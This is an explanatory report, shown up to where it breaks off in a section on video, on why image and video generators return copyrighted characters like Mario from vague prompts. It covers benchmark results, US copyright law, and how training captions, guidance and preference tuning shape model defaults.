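# Copyright infringement risk when image and video models answer vague prompts

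## What happens when a prompt leaves the details open

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators turn a written request, called a prompt, into a picture or a short clip. Both can return a copyrighted character that the user never named, sometimes from only two ordinary words. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* that the prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produces Nintendo's character Mario.

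Many other pictures would have fit that request, such as a young woman in grey overalls or a pixel-art robot holding a wrench. The user specified only an occupation and a setting, and the model added the red cap, bushy moustache and blue overalls that make the plumber recognizable as Nintendo's Mario. He et al. call this mismatch between a general prompt and a specific output indirect anchoring. An indirect anchor is any wording that leads a model to a particular character without naming it.

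The models in that study date from 2023 and early 2024, and image generation has improved a great deal since, but the problem remains. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research company Sony AI, tested fourteen widely used image models in March 2026. All of them readily produced recognisable characters, celebrities or company logos, including when prompts left out the name.

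### How a generator turns words into a picture

Most of the generators in these studies are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise from a random starting point. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned pictures, much of the material gathered from the public web. LAION-5B, a public collection that many developers have used, holds billions of picture-caption pairs, including copyrighted pictures. During training, a program gradually adds random noise to a picture until hardly any of the original is visible. A neural network learns to reverse this process by taking a noisy picture and its caption and predicting either the clean picture or the noise to subtract. Over millions of pictures, it learns how shapes, colours and patterns combine into recognisable things. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* gives the example of a cat driving a car, which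 a system can draw only after learning from earlier examples what cats and cars look like.

Before the caption reaches the network, a component called the text encoder converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers. Texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. Encoders accept a limited amount of text. The one in the Stable Diffusion models takes at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so He and colleagues kept their longest descriptions of characters to about sixty words.

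To make a new picture, the system runs only the backward half. The text encoder converts the user's prompt, and the program fills a canvas with random noise. Steered by the encoded prompt, the network removes the noise in small steps until a finished picture remains. He and colleagues ran three of their models for fifty steps. A setting called guidance controls how strongly the prompt steers each step. The starting noise differs from run to run, so the same prompt produces many different pictures.

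Mario appears regularly even though each run starts from random noise, which should produce a variety of plumbers. A picture has to include details that a prompt can leave out. A user can ask for a plumber without mentioning a face, but a picture of a plumber looking at the viewer needs one, and the network can only build it from what it learned in training. If the training pictures whose captions mention both plumbers and video games mostly show Mario, the network will probably produce something close to his face whatever noise it starts from.

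Video systems take one of two routes. Some first make a still image from the prompt and pass it to a second model that animates it, so whatever character the image model supplies goes straight into the clip. Others go directly from text to moving pictures. VideoFusion, the direct system that He and colleagues tested, produces sixteen frames at a time, and it too returned recognisable characters from a handful of keywords. (A user can also upload a frame from a film and have a model animate it, but that user has chosen what to copy.)

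Some generators may not use diffusion. In 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. *Vi presenterer 4o-bildegenerering*, the Norwegian edition of OpenAI's announcement, includes a sample image of a whiteboard with notes on "one big autoregressive transformer", meaning a network that produces its output piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before. These notes are weak evidence of the product's actual design. GPT Image 1, the version of the model that OpenAI sells to developers, was among the fourteen models that Hoag and colleagues tested, and it produced protected material like the rest. The noise-removal procedure is therefore probably not the only cause. Any system that learns from captioned pictures and has to fill in what a prompt leaves out faces the same problem.

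Memorisation is a model's capacity to reproduce its training material closely. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) cites two foundational results on it. Carlini and colleagues extracted near-verbatim copies of training images from diffusion models, and Somepalli and colleagues found that a nontrivial fraction of generated images replicate particular training images in part or in full.

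### Naming, describing and leaving open

Users can arrive at Mario by three kinds of request, and they differ in what the user knows.

A user can ask for a copyrighted character by name, which He et al. call character name anchoring. It is unsurprising that a model then produces the character. A company that wants to prevent this can check prompts for the name. In tests by He et al., DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image model at the time, answered requests for Mario or Batman by name with a message about its content policy.

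A user can instead describe the character in detail without naming him, asking for a video game plumber in blue overalls with an M on his red hat. This prompt leaves few details open because it specifies most of the features by which people recognise Mario. A model that follows it will draw something close to Mario even with little other information.

A prompt can also be merely vague, leaving open features that the output must have. "Videogame, plumber" leaves open nearly all of them. The film artist Reid Southen and the writer Gary Marcus collected early examples in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, a guest article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum in January 2024. They got a range of studio characters from DALL·E 3 with the words "animated toys", and close likenesses of film frames from Midjourney, a subscription image service, with the single word "screencap". "Animated toys"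 is the better example because plenty of animated toys belong to no studio. A screencap is by definition a capture of an existing film or programme, so the word partly invites a copy, though it leaves the choice of film to the model.

Some well-known prompts are hard to classify as either descriptive or vague. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3 can generate copyrighted motifs without explicit prompt* lists several more prompts from Marcus and Southen, including "video game Italian", which returned Mario again, and "golden droid from a classic sci-fi movie", which returned C-3PO from *Star Wars*. It is hard to think of another golden droid that fits, and a human illustrator given that brief would also draw C-3PO or ask whether the client meant him. A prompt's vagueness depends on how many different pictures would satisfy it, and even a short prompt can leave only one candidate. By that measure, "videogame,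 plumber" is somewhere in the middle, because plumbers are common but only one is famous for being in a video game.

Marcus and Southen looked for striking results and published the ones they found, so their examples prove that vague prompts can return protected characters but not how often this happens. The outcome depends on the product as well as the model. The Decoder noted that they had used Microsoft's Designer, which ran DALL·E 3 without ChatGPT's extra safeguards, and that the same prompts in ChatGPT produced images that raised no copyright problem.

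Research benchmarks mostly test models on detailed descriptions. Hoag and colleagues distinguish inadvertent generation, in which a user does not want to copy, from adversarial generation, in which the user wants the protected character and may be trying to get round a filter. But for prompts without a name, they used the same set of texts to represent both. They gave a language model the character's name and origin and told it to write a description of thirty or sixty words, or a list of up to fifty keywords, without using the name. A user with no character in mind is unlikely to write fifty keywords that fit Wonder Woman. The resulting figures are therefore a fair guide to what happens when a person describes a character on purpose, but a much weaker one when a person wants a generic heroine.

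Vague prompts are riskiest for users who don't intend to get a protected character. Someone who types "Mario" knows whose character will appear, and someone who describes the hat and the overalls almost certainly knows too. A user who asks for animated toys to decorate a party invitation hasn't chosen a character and gets no warning if one appears. After trying neutral prompts such as "outer space bounty hunter", Tom's Hardware's *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot* warned that a user might generate an infringing image and never know it. Almost everyone recognises Mario and can discard the picture, but Hoag and colleagues point out that less mainstream characters may be less apparent to users, and so more likely to end up in something a user publishes. For example, a shopkeeper may not know that the robot on a new flyer comes from a Japanese cartoon.

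A model that returns Mario when asked for a plumber from a video game has followed the prompt. Prompt adherence is how fully the output shows what the prompt asks for, and developers compete on it. OpenAI billed its GPT-4o image generator as more responsive to prompts than earlier ones, according to GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons*. He et al. measured something close to prompt adherence. For each character, they wrote down a general trait, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse, and had a second model estimate the probability that the picture showed it. Both Mickey and a newly invented cartoon mouse would pass this test.

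How closely a picture follows a vague prompt doesn't show whether it is a copy, because the user left out the features that would make it one. But when a detailed prompt describes Mario's hat, the letter on it and his overalls, a model that includes more of these features produces a picture closer to Mario. The common claim that models which follow prompts more closely carry a greater risk of infringement is therefore easy to argue for detailed prompts, but it needs much more support for vague ones.

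### What copyright protects

In the United States, copyright gives its owner exclusive rights, including the rights to reproduce a work, distribute it and prepare derivative works, which are new works based on it. Copyright protects expression, the particular form an author gives to an idea, but not the idea itself. Anyone may draw a plumber who has adventures in a video game, because Nintendo's copyright covers only its own expression of that idea.

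With most pictures, a court can compare the accused picture fairly directly with the original. Characters are harder to compare because a character is made up of its key features taken together, and if those are distinctive enough, it can be protected apart from any single picture of it. A new drawing in a new pose can therefore infringe without matching any earlier drawing line for line. Borrowing a phrase from the legal scholar Matthew Sag, He and colleagues call characters "abstractly" protected.

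Mickey Mouse wore no gloves in the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie*. When He and colleagues wrote, US copyright in that version had expired but the familiar gloved Mickey was still protected, so whether Mickey was free to draw could depend partly on his gloves. The earliest cartoons with gloves, from 1929, have since lost protection too. A user who types "cartoon mouse" does not control which version the model produces.

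Copyright infringement under US law requires substantial similarity, meaning a sufficient likeness in the protected expression. Researchers cannot run that test on thousands of images, so they check whether a viewer, or a model standing in for one, would recognise the character. He and colleagues consider recognition closely associated with a higher chance of infringement, but Hoag and colleagues state that their own results do not assess legal risk. The Hoag benchmark also includes logos and celebrities, which raise questions of trademark and of people's rights over their own likeness, and those follow different rules from copyright.

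Copyright generally does not protect style. In 2025, ChatGPT users flooded social media with pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. A family photograph redone in soft Ghibli colours imitates only that style, but adding one of the studio's creatures to the background also copies a character, which copyright can protect. Artists who object to imitation have therefore challenged the copying of their works. The illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued three companies in January 2023. Center for Art Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Artists Intellectual Property* (2024) describes their case as a challenge to the use of their registered pictures in developing image generators.

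A vague prompt is a request for an idea, and the infringement risk arises when the model produces someone's expression of that idea. In September 2025 Warner Bros. Discovery sued Midjourney, alleging among other things that the service returns its superheroes to users who type "classic comic book superhero battle". IPWatchdog's *Warner Bros. Complaint Alleges Midjourney’s Copyright Infringement is ‘Systematic’ and ‘Willful’* (2025) noted that this prompt names none of them. Anyone may draw a superhero battle, which is an idea, but Batman is protected expression, and whether the user or the company is responsible when he appears is in dispute.

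## How often models produce characters nobody named

In 2024, He and colleagues built a test of how often models return characters that nobody named, using a fixed list of characters, a set of prompts and a way to judge the pictures. The work appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. The list has fifty popular characters, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and SpongeBob SquarePants, from eighteen studios and subsidiaries. The researchers tested four image models that anyone can download and run (Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α and DeepFloyd IF), along with DALL·E 3 and the video model VideoFusion. Most of their detailed figures are for Playground v2.5, which they picked for its picture quality.

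### Scoring the pictures

The researchers used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, to check whether each picture showed a copyrighted character and, if so, which one. Each run produces one picture for each of fifty characters, and the score, called DETECT, is the number of those characters that GPT-4V finds. Most of the published scores are averages over three runs. A user who keeps trying will get more characters than the score suggests, because a character that appears in one picture out of ten will usually count as absent.

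Six of the researchers labelled 200 generated pictures to check GPT-4V's verdicts. GPT-4V agreed with their majority verdict on 82.5% of the pictures, and on 80% in a further test with fifty other characters. An error rate of nearly one in five is enough to shift any single score by several characters. Comparisons between two kinds of prompt are more reliable because GPT-4V scores both.

A model that answered every request with a random picture would score close to zero on DETECT but be useless. He et al. therefore also measured consistency with what the user wanted (CONS) by averaging their general-trait probabilities (for Mickey Mouse, that the picture shows a "cartoon mouse") over the fifty characters. CONS was about 0.74 when they gave Playground the characters' names. It fell to 0.33 when they replaced three letters of each name at random, and only one of the fifty characters appeared.

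With the names spelled correctly, Playground produced about 30 of the 50 characters (60%). The other open image models ranged from about 25 (PixArt-α) to about 34 (DeepFloyd IF), and the video model VideoFusion produced about 28. Changing one letter of each name cut Playground's total to 8. Because models can fail to draw a famous character even when the prompt names it, the rates for prompts without names are best compared with this 60% rather than with 100%.

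### Which words bring a character back

For prompts without names, GPT-4 described each character's looks in about 60 words. From these descriptions, Playground produced about 24 of the 50 characters (48%). In a separate experiment, the average was 21. Prompts without names therefore produced only six to nine fewer characters than prompts with them.

Keywords worked about as well. For each character, GPT-4 listed fifty words that described its appearance or were closely related to it. He et al. then compared ways of picking the words most likely to produce the character.

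One way to find words that lead a model to produce a character without naming it is to count how many documents in the text that models learn from contain both a candidate word and the character's name. If captions that mention Mario often mention plumbers too, "plumber" moves up Mario's list. For this count, called co-occurrence, He and colleagues used the picture captions of LAION-2B and three collections of ordinary text. The LAION captions usually gave the most effective words, and the researchers suggest this is because image models train on captioned pictures more often than on plain text.

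Their other method compares the lists of numbers that the model's text encoder produces. If g(C) is the list for the character's name and g(w) the list for a candidate word, the word's score is their cosine similarity:

g(C) · g(w) / (‖g(C)‖ ‖g(w)‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the lists' lengths as vectors, so that only their direction affects the score. The score is 1 when the lists point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. A high score means the generator receives similar numbers for the word and the name, so the researchers expected such words to make it more likely to produce the character.

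The choice of words in a prompt can matter more than the number of words. Five keywords chosen from LAION captions produced about 20 characters, nearly as many as a sixty-word description. The top twenty keywords produced more than the descriptions did, whether the researchers ranked the keywords by captions or by embedding similarity. In another comparison, which used lists described only as "curated", twenty keywords produced 28 characters and fifty produced almost 30, about as many as the character's name did. But ten words from the curated lists produced only 14, fewer than five words from the captions.

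The wording of a full description also affects how often a model produces the character. GPT-4 wrote a hundred descriptions of each character, and the researchers ranked them by how similar their encoded form was to the encoded name. The most similar descriptions produced 24 characters (26 according to an appendix), and the least similar produced 16. All the descriptions were about the same length and covered the same characters, so the gap comes from the choice of details and phrasing. Two users with the same idea for a hero could face quite different risks without knowing it.

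The method also worked on other systems. The gap between how often caption keywords and descriptions produced characters was even smaller on VideoFusion than on the image model. DALL·E 3 refused requests that named a character but drew recognisable characters from some of the sixty-word descriptions. Luxi He and colleagues published examples of this but did not report how often it happened.

These scores do not support the claim that models which follow prompts more closely copy more, even for prompts that name the character, where the claim should be easiest to confirm. When the researchers used names as prompts, the open image models with higher CONS scores produced fewer characters. PixArt-α scored highest of the four (0.79) and produced the fewest, and DeepFloyd IF scored lowest (0.71) and produced the most, with Playground and Stable Diffusion XL in between. Within Playground, going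 from ten curated keywords to fifty doubled the number of characters but raised CONS only from 0.76 to 0.78. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and CONS checks for one general trait, not for everything in a prompt.

### Six famous characters and human judges

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*, used human judges instead of an automatic one. They tested six characters from some of the highest-grossing media franchises: Spider-Man, Iron Man, the Hulk, Mario, Batman and Superman. One set of prompts asked for each character by name. For the other set, GPT-4 wrote descriptions that left out the name but were meant to get image models to draw a similar character. Five people who knew the characters judged whether each image resembled the intended character.

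The table shows each system's average over the six characters, rounded to whole percentages, and the characters it produced least and most often from description prompts.

| System | By name | By description | Lowest and highest by description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1-5 | 98% | 32% | Iron Man 7%, Spider-Man 57% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 54% | Mario 10%, Superman 94% |
| Stable Diffusion XL-turbo | 100% | 62% | Mario 6%, Superman 94% |
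| Kandinsky 2-1 | 100% | 73% | Iron Man 30%, Superman 89% |
| Stable Video Diffusion 1.1 | 100% | 77% | Iron Man 46%, Superman 90% |
| DALL·E 3, developer access | 95% | no figure | no figure |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | no figure | 56% | Mario 35%, Spider-Man 83% |
| DALL·E 3 in Microsoft Designer | 100% | 73% | Batman 43%, Spider-Man 100% |
| Midjourney | 100% | 93% | Batman 86%, Spider-Man 100% |

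These rates are much higher than those of He and colleagues, and the design explains at least part of the difference. All six characters are extremely famous. The judges also knew which character to look for and had to decide only whether the picture was similar, which is a more lenient test than spotting a character unprompted. The descriptions were also very revealing. Mario's described a plump plumber with a thick black moustache, a red cap and blue overalls, in front of mushroom-shaped houses, so a picture that followed it faithfully would be hard to tell from Mario.

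Even so, two Stable Diffusion models produced him in less than 10% of pictures, while Midjourney did so in 95%. Shorter prompts may explain part of that gap, because Wang and colleagues kept descriptions for the Stable Diffusion models to fifty tokens to fit their text encoder. But with the same short format, those two models produced Superman more than 90% of the time. A model's average therefore doesn't show the large differences between characters.

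Given descriptions of the characters, DALL·E 3 returned them in 56% of cases inside ChatGPT and 73% in Microsoft Designer, which shows that the product around a model matters. This fits The Decoder's observation that ChatGPT had extra safeguards, though more than half of the pictures made there still showed the characters. The figures for DALL·E 3 and Midjourney are rough because each rests on only twenty pictures. A rate near 50% from a sample that small could easily be off by twenty percentage points.

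### Results from 2026

Those studies used models from 2024 or earlier. For more recent image models, the most detailed figures come from the March 2026 tests by Hoag and colleagues. They tested 201 characters, celebrities and company logos, with nine prompts for each and two pictures per prompt. Their main measure is the share of attempts that return recognisable protected material, with refusals counted as attempts that returned none.

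Averaged over the fourteen models, the rate was about 50% for prompts with a name and 27–28% for prompts without one, whether they were short descriptions, long descriptions or keyword lists. The rate without names varied widely by subject. It was 47–48% for superheroes and villains, 27–28% for characters from comics, cartoons and video games, and 7–8% for celebrities, whose written descriptions were often generic.

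The share of keyword lists that produced a recognisable character also varied widely between models. For superheroes, it ranged from 16% for Amazon's Titan Image G2, which refused many prompts, to 69% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an open model that refused none. For video game characters, it was 51% for Google's Imagen 4 and 10% for Amazon's Nova Canvas.

The drop from about 48% in 2024 to 27–28% in 2026 is not evidence of progress, because the studies used different methods. The later study used a longer list with less famous subjects, and it counted refusals. It also took its descriptions from Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model that made mistakes, such as giving Wonder Woman golden hair instead of black. Another prompt for her, however, made her easy to identify with keywords such as "golden lasso", "tiara" and "amazonian armor".

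The automatic judge is another weak point. Hoag and colleagues used an open model, Qwen3-VL, which judged 67.7% of their labelled test pictures correctly and tended to find protected material in pictures labelled as having none. Its published scores imply that it flagged close to half of the pictures human checkers had marked as not showing the intended subject. Some of those flags may have been correct, because the judge looked for any character, celebrity or logo, and a picture without Batman can still contain a Nike logo. For the same reason, a flagged picture in the main results may not show the character the prompt described.

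Other automatic judges make similar mistakes. In *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on pictures of well-known characters and ambiguous pictures that did not infringe. According to Hoag and colleagues, the models found more than 80% of the real cases, but more than 40% of the pictures they flagged were false alarms. Rates from automatic judges are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for famous characters. For obscure characters the rates may be too low, since a judge can't recognise a character it has never learned.

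A test from October 2026 covers newer systems, but in much less detail. VN.ai, a startup that checks generative AI for copyright violations, published its first quarterly report on fifteen popular models. According to an account of the report on the Russian film site Фильм Про, *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, all fifteen produced a protected character at least once when the prompt did not name it. The models included Google's Nano Banana and ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.5. Midjourney v8.1 reproduced the Hollywood studios' characters most often.

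The article omits the number of prompts, their wording, and who judged the results, so "at least once" is hard to interpret. If a model returns an unrequested character in only 3 of every 1,000 pictures, a tester who makes 1,000 pictures has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The finding does show that all of these models had the problem in late 2026, which agrees with what Hoag and colleagues found in March. VN.ai has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious, but that isn't evidence that its count is wrong.

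The VN.ai report measured brand safety by how often a model put well-known characters into unsuitable scenes, such as violence or drug use. According to Фильм Про, the rate was 37% for Midjourney with text prompts and 55% for MiniMax H3, a Chinese model, when it made video from a supplied image. These are not infringement rates, since a picture of Mickey Mouse baking a cake could infringe without counting toward them.

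The evidence is thinnest for video. The VideoFusion and Stable Video Diffusion figures are more than two years old. Stable Video Diffusion also animates a still image, so its characters may come from an image model. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* offers a newer dataset, but it covers cases in which a user supplies a copyrighted picture to animate. It excludes characters that a model reproduces from its training, so it gives no rate for vague prompts.

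### How far the rates apply to ordinary prompts

The prompts in He et al. and Wang et al., like the Hoag descriptions, start from a character and derive the wording from it. A user who wants a hero for a school poster would write a much less specific prompt, and could be far less likely to get any protected character.

The short keyword prompts are the closest to vague prompts, since a person might type "videogame, plumber" with no character in mind. But the researchers found their keywords by searching for the words that worked best, and most users will not happen to type the five most effective ones. The result shows that ordinary-looking words can be enough to produce a character, but not how often people use those words.

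Testing well-known characters also raises the measured rates. In the Hoag benchmark, well-known subjects appeared 1.7 times as often as less well-known ones. Hoag and colleagues warn that this may exaggerate the difference, because their judge also recognises famous subjects more easily. It is still plausible that models produce famous characters more often, since these characters probably appear in more training pictures. A rate measured on Spider-Man and Superman is a poor guide to how often models produce a minor character from a regional comic.

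A picture of a recognisable character does not automatically infringe copyright. The fifty characters that He and colleagues studied include Cinderella, Snow White and Peter Pan, all from stories older than Disney's films. Anyone may draw a new Cinderella, so a picture of her raises a copyright problem only if it takes protected features from Disney's version or another protected one. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) makes a related distinction between what a model retains from training and what copyright protects. A model may closely reproduce a standard T-shirt mannequin, but something so generic probably has little or no protection. Distinctive characters such as Pikachu get much stronger protection, so a recognisable Pikachu is a better warning sign of infringement.

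None of these studies measures how often ordinary prompts from real users return a protected character nobody asked for. He and colleagues collected 200 ordinary prompts from a public benchmark, but they selected ones unlikely to cause copyright problems and used them only to test software that screens prompts. To measure how often it happens, researchers would need to take a random sample of real prompts, remove those that name or deliberately describe a character, run the rest, and have people check the pictures. The companies that run the services are best placed to do this because they receive the prompts.

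Even a very low rate could add up to many pictures. In a 2024 study, Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that people made more than 18 billion images with AI in a single year. If one in 10,000 of those contained a character the user had not asked for, the total would be more than 1.8 million.

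## How a model fills in what the prompt omits

A prompt determines a probability distribution over possible pictures, some much more likely than others. When the prompt leaves out a detail, such as the colour of a table or the shape of a cookie, the model has defaults, which are the choices its training made likely for the prompt's wording.

### Defaults learned from captioned pictures

These defaults can be very strong. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) analysed 720,000 images from twelve models and found limited variety in all of them. Cookies, for example, were round 98% of the time.

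Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, compared what models draw by default with what they can draw on request. They wrote prompts about thirty everyday subjects, such as tables, birds and aeroplanes, without specifying the subjects' visible attributes. One prompt was "A table in a living room". The four models they tested mostly returned wooden tables, perched birds and passenger planes, but could usually draw a glass table or a military plane when a prompt asked for one.

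To find out where the defaults come from, Teotia and colleagues trained one model on a known collection of captioned pictures. They scored how common each attribute was in the training pictures and in the model's output. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. For instance, ceramic bowls were more common than wooden ones in both. Some attributes did not fit this pattern, such as flying birds, which were fairly common in the training pictures but rare in the output. The training pictures are therefore a strong but incomplete guide to what a model will add.

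Rassin and colleagues identify captions that leave out details as a key reason for the lack of variety. This is probably because people seldom mention what is normal. The caption of a round cookie just says "cookie", while that of a star-shaped one probably mentions the star, so the model learns to associate the word "cookie" on its own with round cookies.

A model can similarly associate a character with a combination of ordinary words, even when no single word suggests that character. Most pictures captioned "plumber" presumably show people fixing pipes, and most captioned "video game" show screens, controllers or many different games, but the two terms together suggest Mario.

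He et al. proposed this explanation for indirect anchors. Their finding that words from picture captions worked especially well supports it, but only indirectly. A stronger test would be to train two models on the same pictures, with the word "plumber" removed from Mario's captions for one of them, and compare what each generates for "videogame, plumber".

### How guidance strengthens an association

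If 60% of the training pictures that fit a prompt show Mario, a model that had learned the data perfectly would return Mario about 60% of the time. Most generators instead sample with classifier-free guidance, introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) as a way to trade variety for picture quality.

The method needs a network that can predict both with and without a prompt. Developers get one by removing the captions from a random selection of training examples, as *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes. When the system makes a picture, it runs both predictions at every step and combines them:

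guided prediction = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

The conditional prediction uses the prompt, the unconditional one doesn't, and w is the guidance strength. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the result is the conditional prediction. Above 1, the system exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Suppose the network predicts a redness of 10 for one spot without the prompt and 14 with it. At w = 3 the guided prediction is 10 + 3 × (14 − 10) = 22, which is redder than either prediction.

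Settings well above 1 are normal. Hoag and colleagues ran their three open models at 7.5, and Teotia and colleagues used the same value for their main tests. (Some papers count from the conditional prediction instead, so their 0 corresponds to w = 1 here.) According to *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026), values above 1 make pictures more faithful to the prompt but often reduce variety and oversaturate the colours.

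Probability theory gives an approximate account of what guidance does to the mix of pictures. Let p(x) be how common a picture x is overall, and p(c|x) the probability that a picture like x carries the caption c. Guidance then roughly samples pictures in proportion to

p(x) · p(c|x)^w

The reason is that each of the network's predictions amounts to a direction towards more probable pictures, or in mathematical terms a gradient (∇) of log-probability. Bayes' rule gives the difference between the two directions:

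∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x) = ∇ log p(c|x)

The difference therefore points towards pictures that fit the caption better. Multiplying it by w has the same effect as raising p(c|x) to the power w.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose 2% of training pictures show Mario, 8% show generic plumbers, and nothing else fits the prompt "videogame, plumber". A picture of Mario fits the prompt with probability 0.6, and a picture of a generic plumber with probability 0.1.

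| Guidance w | Weight of Mario | Weight of generic plumbers | Mario's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 | 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.02 × 0.6² = 0.0072 | 0.08 × 0.1² = 0.0008 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.02 × 0.6³ = 0.00432 | 0.08 × 0.1³ = 0.00008 | 98% |

In this example, generic plumbers are four times as common as Mario, but Mario fits the caption six times as well. The odds of getting Mario are therefore 0.25 × 6^w, where w is the guidance weight, so each extra unit of guidance multiplies the odds by six. With enough guidance, a moderate association in the training data makes Mario almost certain to appear in the output.

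Real samplers follow this formula only roughly, because they apply guidance to noisy pictures at every step. *What does guidance do?* (2024) explains that adding noise to the reweighted pictures gives a different result from combining the predictions for noisy ones. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) also found a mismatch in models that fill in masked pieces of data instead of removing continuous noise.

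An experiment on a recent image model shows one way the formula falls short. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested FLUX-Klein-9B, a flow model. Flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models, learn a smooth path from noise to picture. The researchers chose prompts whose pictures at w = 1 split about evenly between two outcomes, such as a subject facing left or right. They then raised the guidance while reusing the same 512 starting noises.

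As guidance rose, one outcome took a growing share of the pictures. It was the outcome the model produced when the researchers removed the coarse structure from the starting noise, as their theory had predicted. Under the simple formula, an even split should stay even if both outcomes fit the prompt equally well, as facing left and facing right presumably do. Guidance can therefore narrow the output even when the prompt favours neither outcome. The narrowing was limited, and some pictures of the other kind remained at high guidance. The 98% in the toy example indicates the direction of the effect, not its size in any real model.

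These effects also occur in systems without a visible guidance setting. Pfrommer and colleagues note that guidance is also standard in masked and autoregressive image generators. Developers routinely train a single faster network to imitate a guided one, and the faster network inherits any bias that guidance introduced.

### Better captions, preference tuning and sameness

Developers have other ways to make models follow prompts more closely. In 2023, James Betker and colleagues at OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 mostly on long, machine-written captions instead of the short, incomplete ones found on the web, and reported that this made the model follow prompts better.

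Detailed training captions could make a vague prompt more or less likely to reproduce a character. If a machine-written caption describes Mario's cap, moustache and overalls without naming him, the model learns to connect those words with his picture, and a user's description becomes more likely to produce him. But the model also learns from detailed captions that a cap, a moustache and overalls are separate things that can change independently. And if captions regularly mention that a cookie is round, the word "cookie" alone no longer has to imply a round one. Judging by the findings of Rassin and colleagues, that should increase variety. It is unclear which effect is larger for characters.

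Tuning on human preferences has a better documented cost. Developers collect people's choices between pictures, train a scoring model to predict those choices, and then adjust the generator to earn higher scores. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, give the best solution to the usual form of this problem:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β sets how strongly the tuning holds the model to its original behaviour. When β is small, even slight differences in score have large effects. If two pictures are equally likely before tuning and score 0.9 and 0.8, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. As β approaches zero, the model produces only the highest-scoring picture for each prompt.

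Liu and colleagues measured the loss of variety in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-based model. A standard tuning method raised the model's average score on PickScore, a scoring model, from 0.17 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also lowered the Vendi score, which roughly counts the distinct pictures in a set, from 72.7 to 36.2. Their own method, which also rewards variety, reached a PickScore of 0.91 and a Vendi score of 44.0, so some of the lost variety was avoidable, though most of it did not return.

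PickScore reflects both how much people like a picture and how well it matches the prompt, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a closer match. The study also didn't test characters. My guess is that preference tuning would make famous cartoon heroes more common if people tend to prefer their polished look.

Users notice the lack of variety when they rerun a prompt. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found little variation across repeated samples from two fast image models, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell. Optimising the starting noise produced much more variety without changing the models or reducing picture quality. The models could therefore produce other pictures, but seldom did so from ordinary random noise.

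*Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) made the pictures from flow models more varied by changing how the models sample. In tests on Qwen-Image and Sana-1.5, the pictures matched their prompts about as well as before. Following the prompt therefore doesn't require the pictures to be so alike.

Less variety also doesn't, by itself, make protected characters more common. If a model returns a protected character 30% of the time for each of a hundred vague prompts, a less varied model might return one every time for thirty of those prompts and never for the other seventy. The average is still 30%, but regenerating no longer helps a user with one of the thirty prompts. The average rises only if the loss of variety favours protected characters, as it does with guidance in the toy example.

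Evidence is mixed on whether newer models produce less varied images than older ones. Rassin and colleagues found clearly less variety in stronger models. Teotia and colleagues found that variety declined slightly with model size, and FLUX.1-dev, the largest of their four models, had the least varied defaults. But *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) found that newer models did best. People compared sets of eight pictures from five models, and none of the others was rated significantly more varied than Google's Imagen 3 or Flux 1.1. Two older Google models, Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2, were not rated significantly more varied than any other model.

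Differences in method may explain the conflict. Albuquerque and colleagues told their raters which attribute to look at, such as the colour of an apple, because people did no better than chance in a pilot test without that instruction. A model can vary the colour of its apples widely and still give every video game plumber the same face. The comparisons by Teotia, Liu and Albuquerque include Muse, which is a masked model rather than a diffusion model, but no autoregressive generator, so little is known about how varied the images from autoregressive models are when a prompt is vague.

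### Why video leaves more to fill in

A video prompt has to determine much more than an image prompt of the same length. In July 2026, ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* introduced Seedance 2.5, a model that generates up to thirty seconds of video with sound in a single pass, twice the previous limit. A clip can contain several connected shots that tell a small story.

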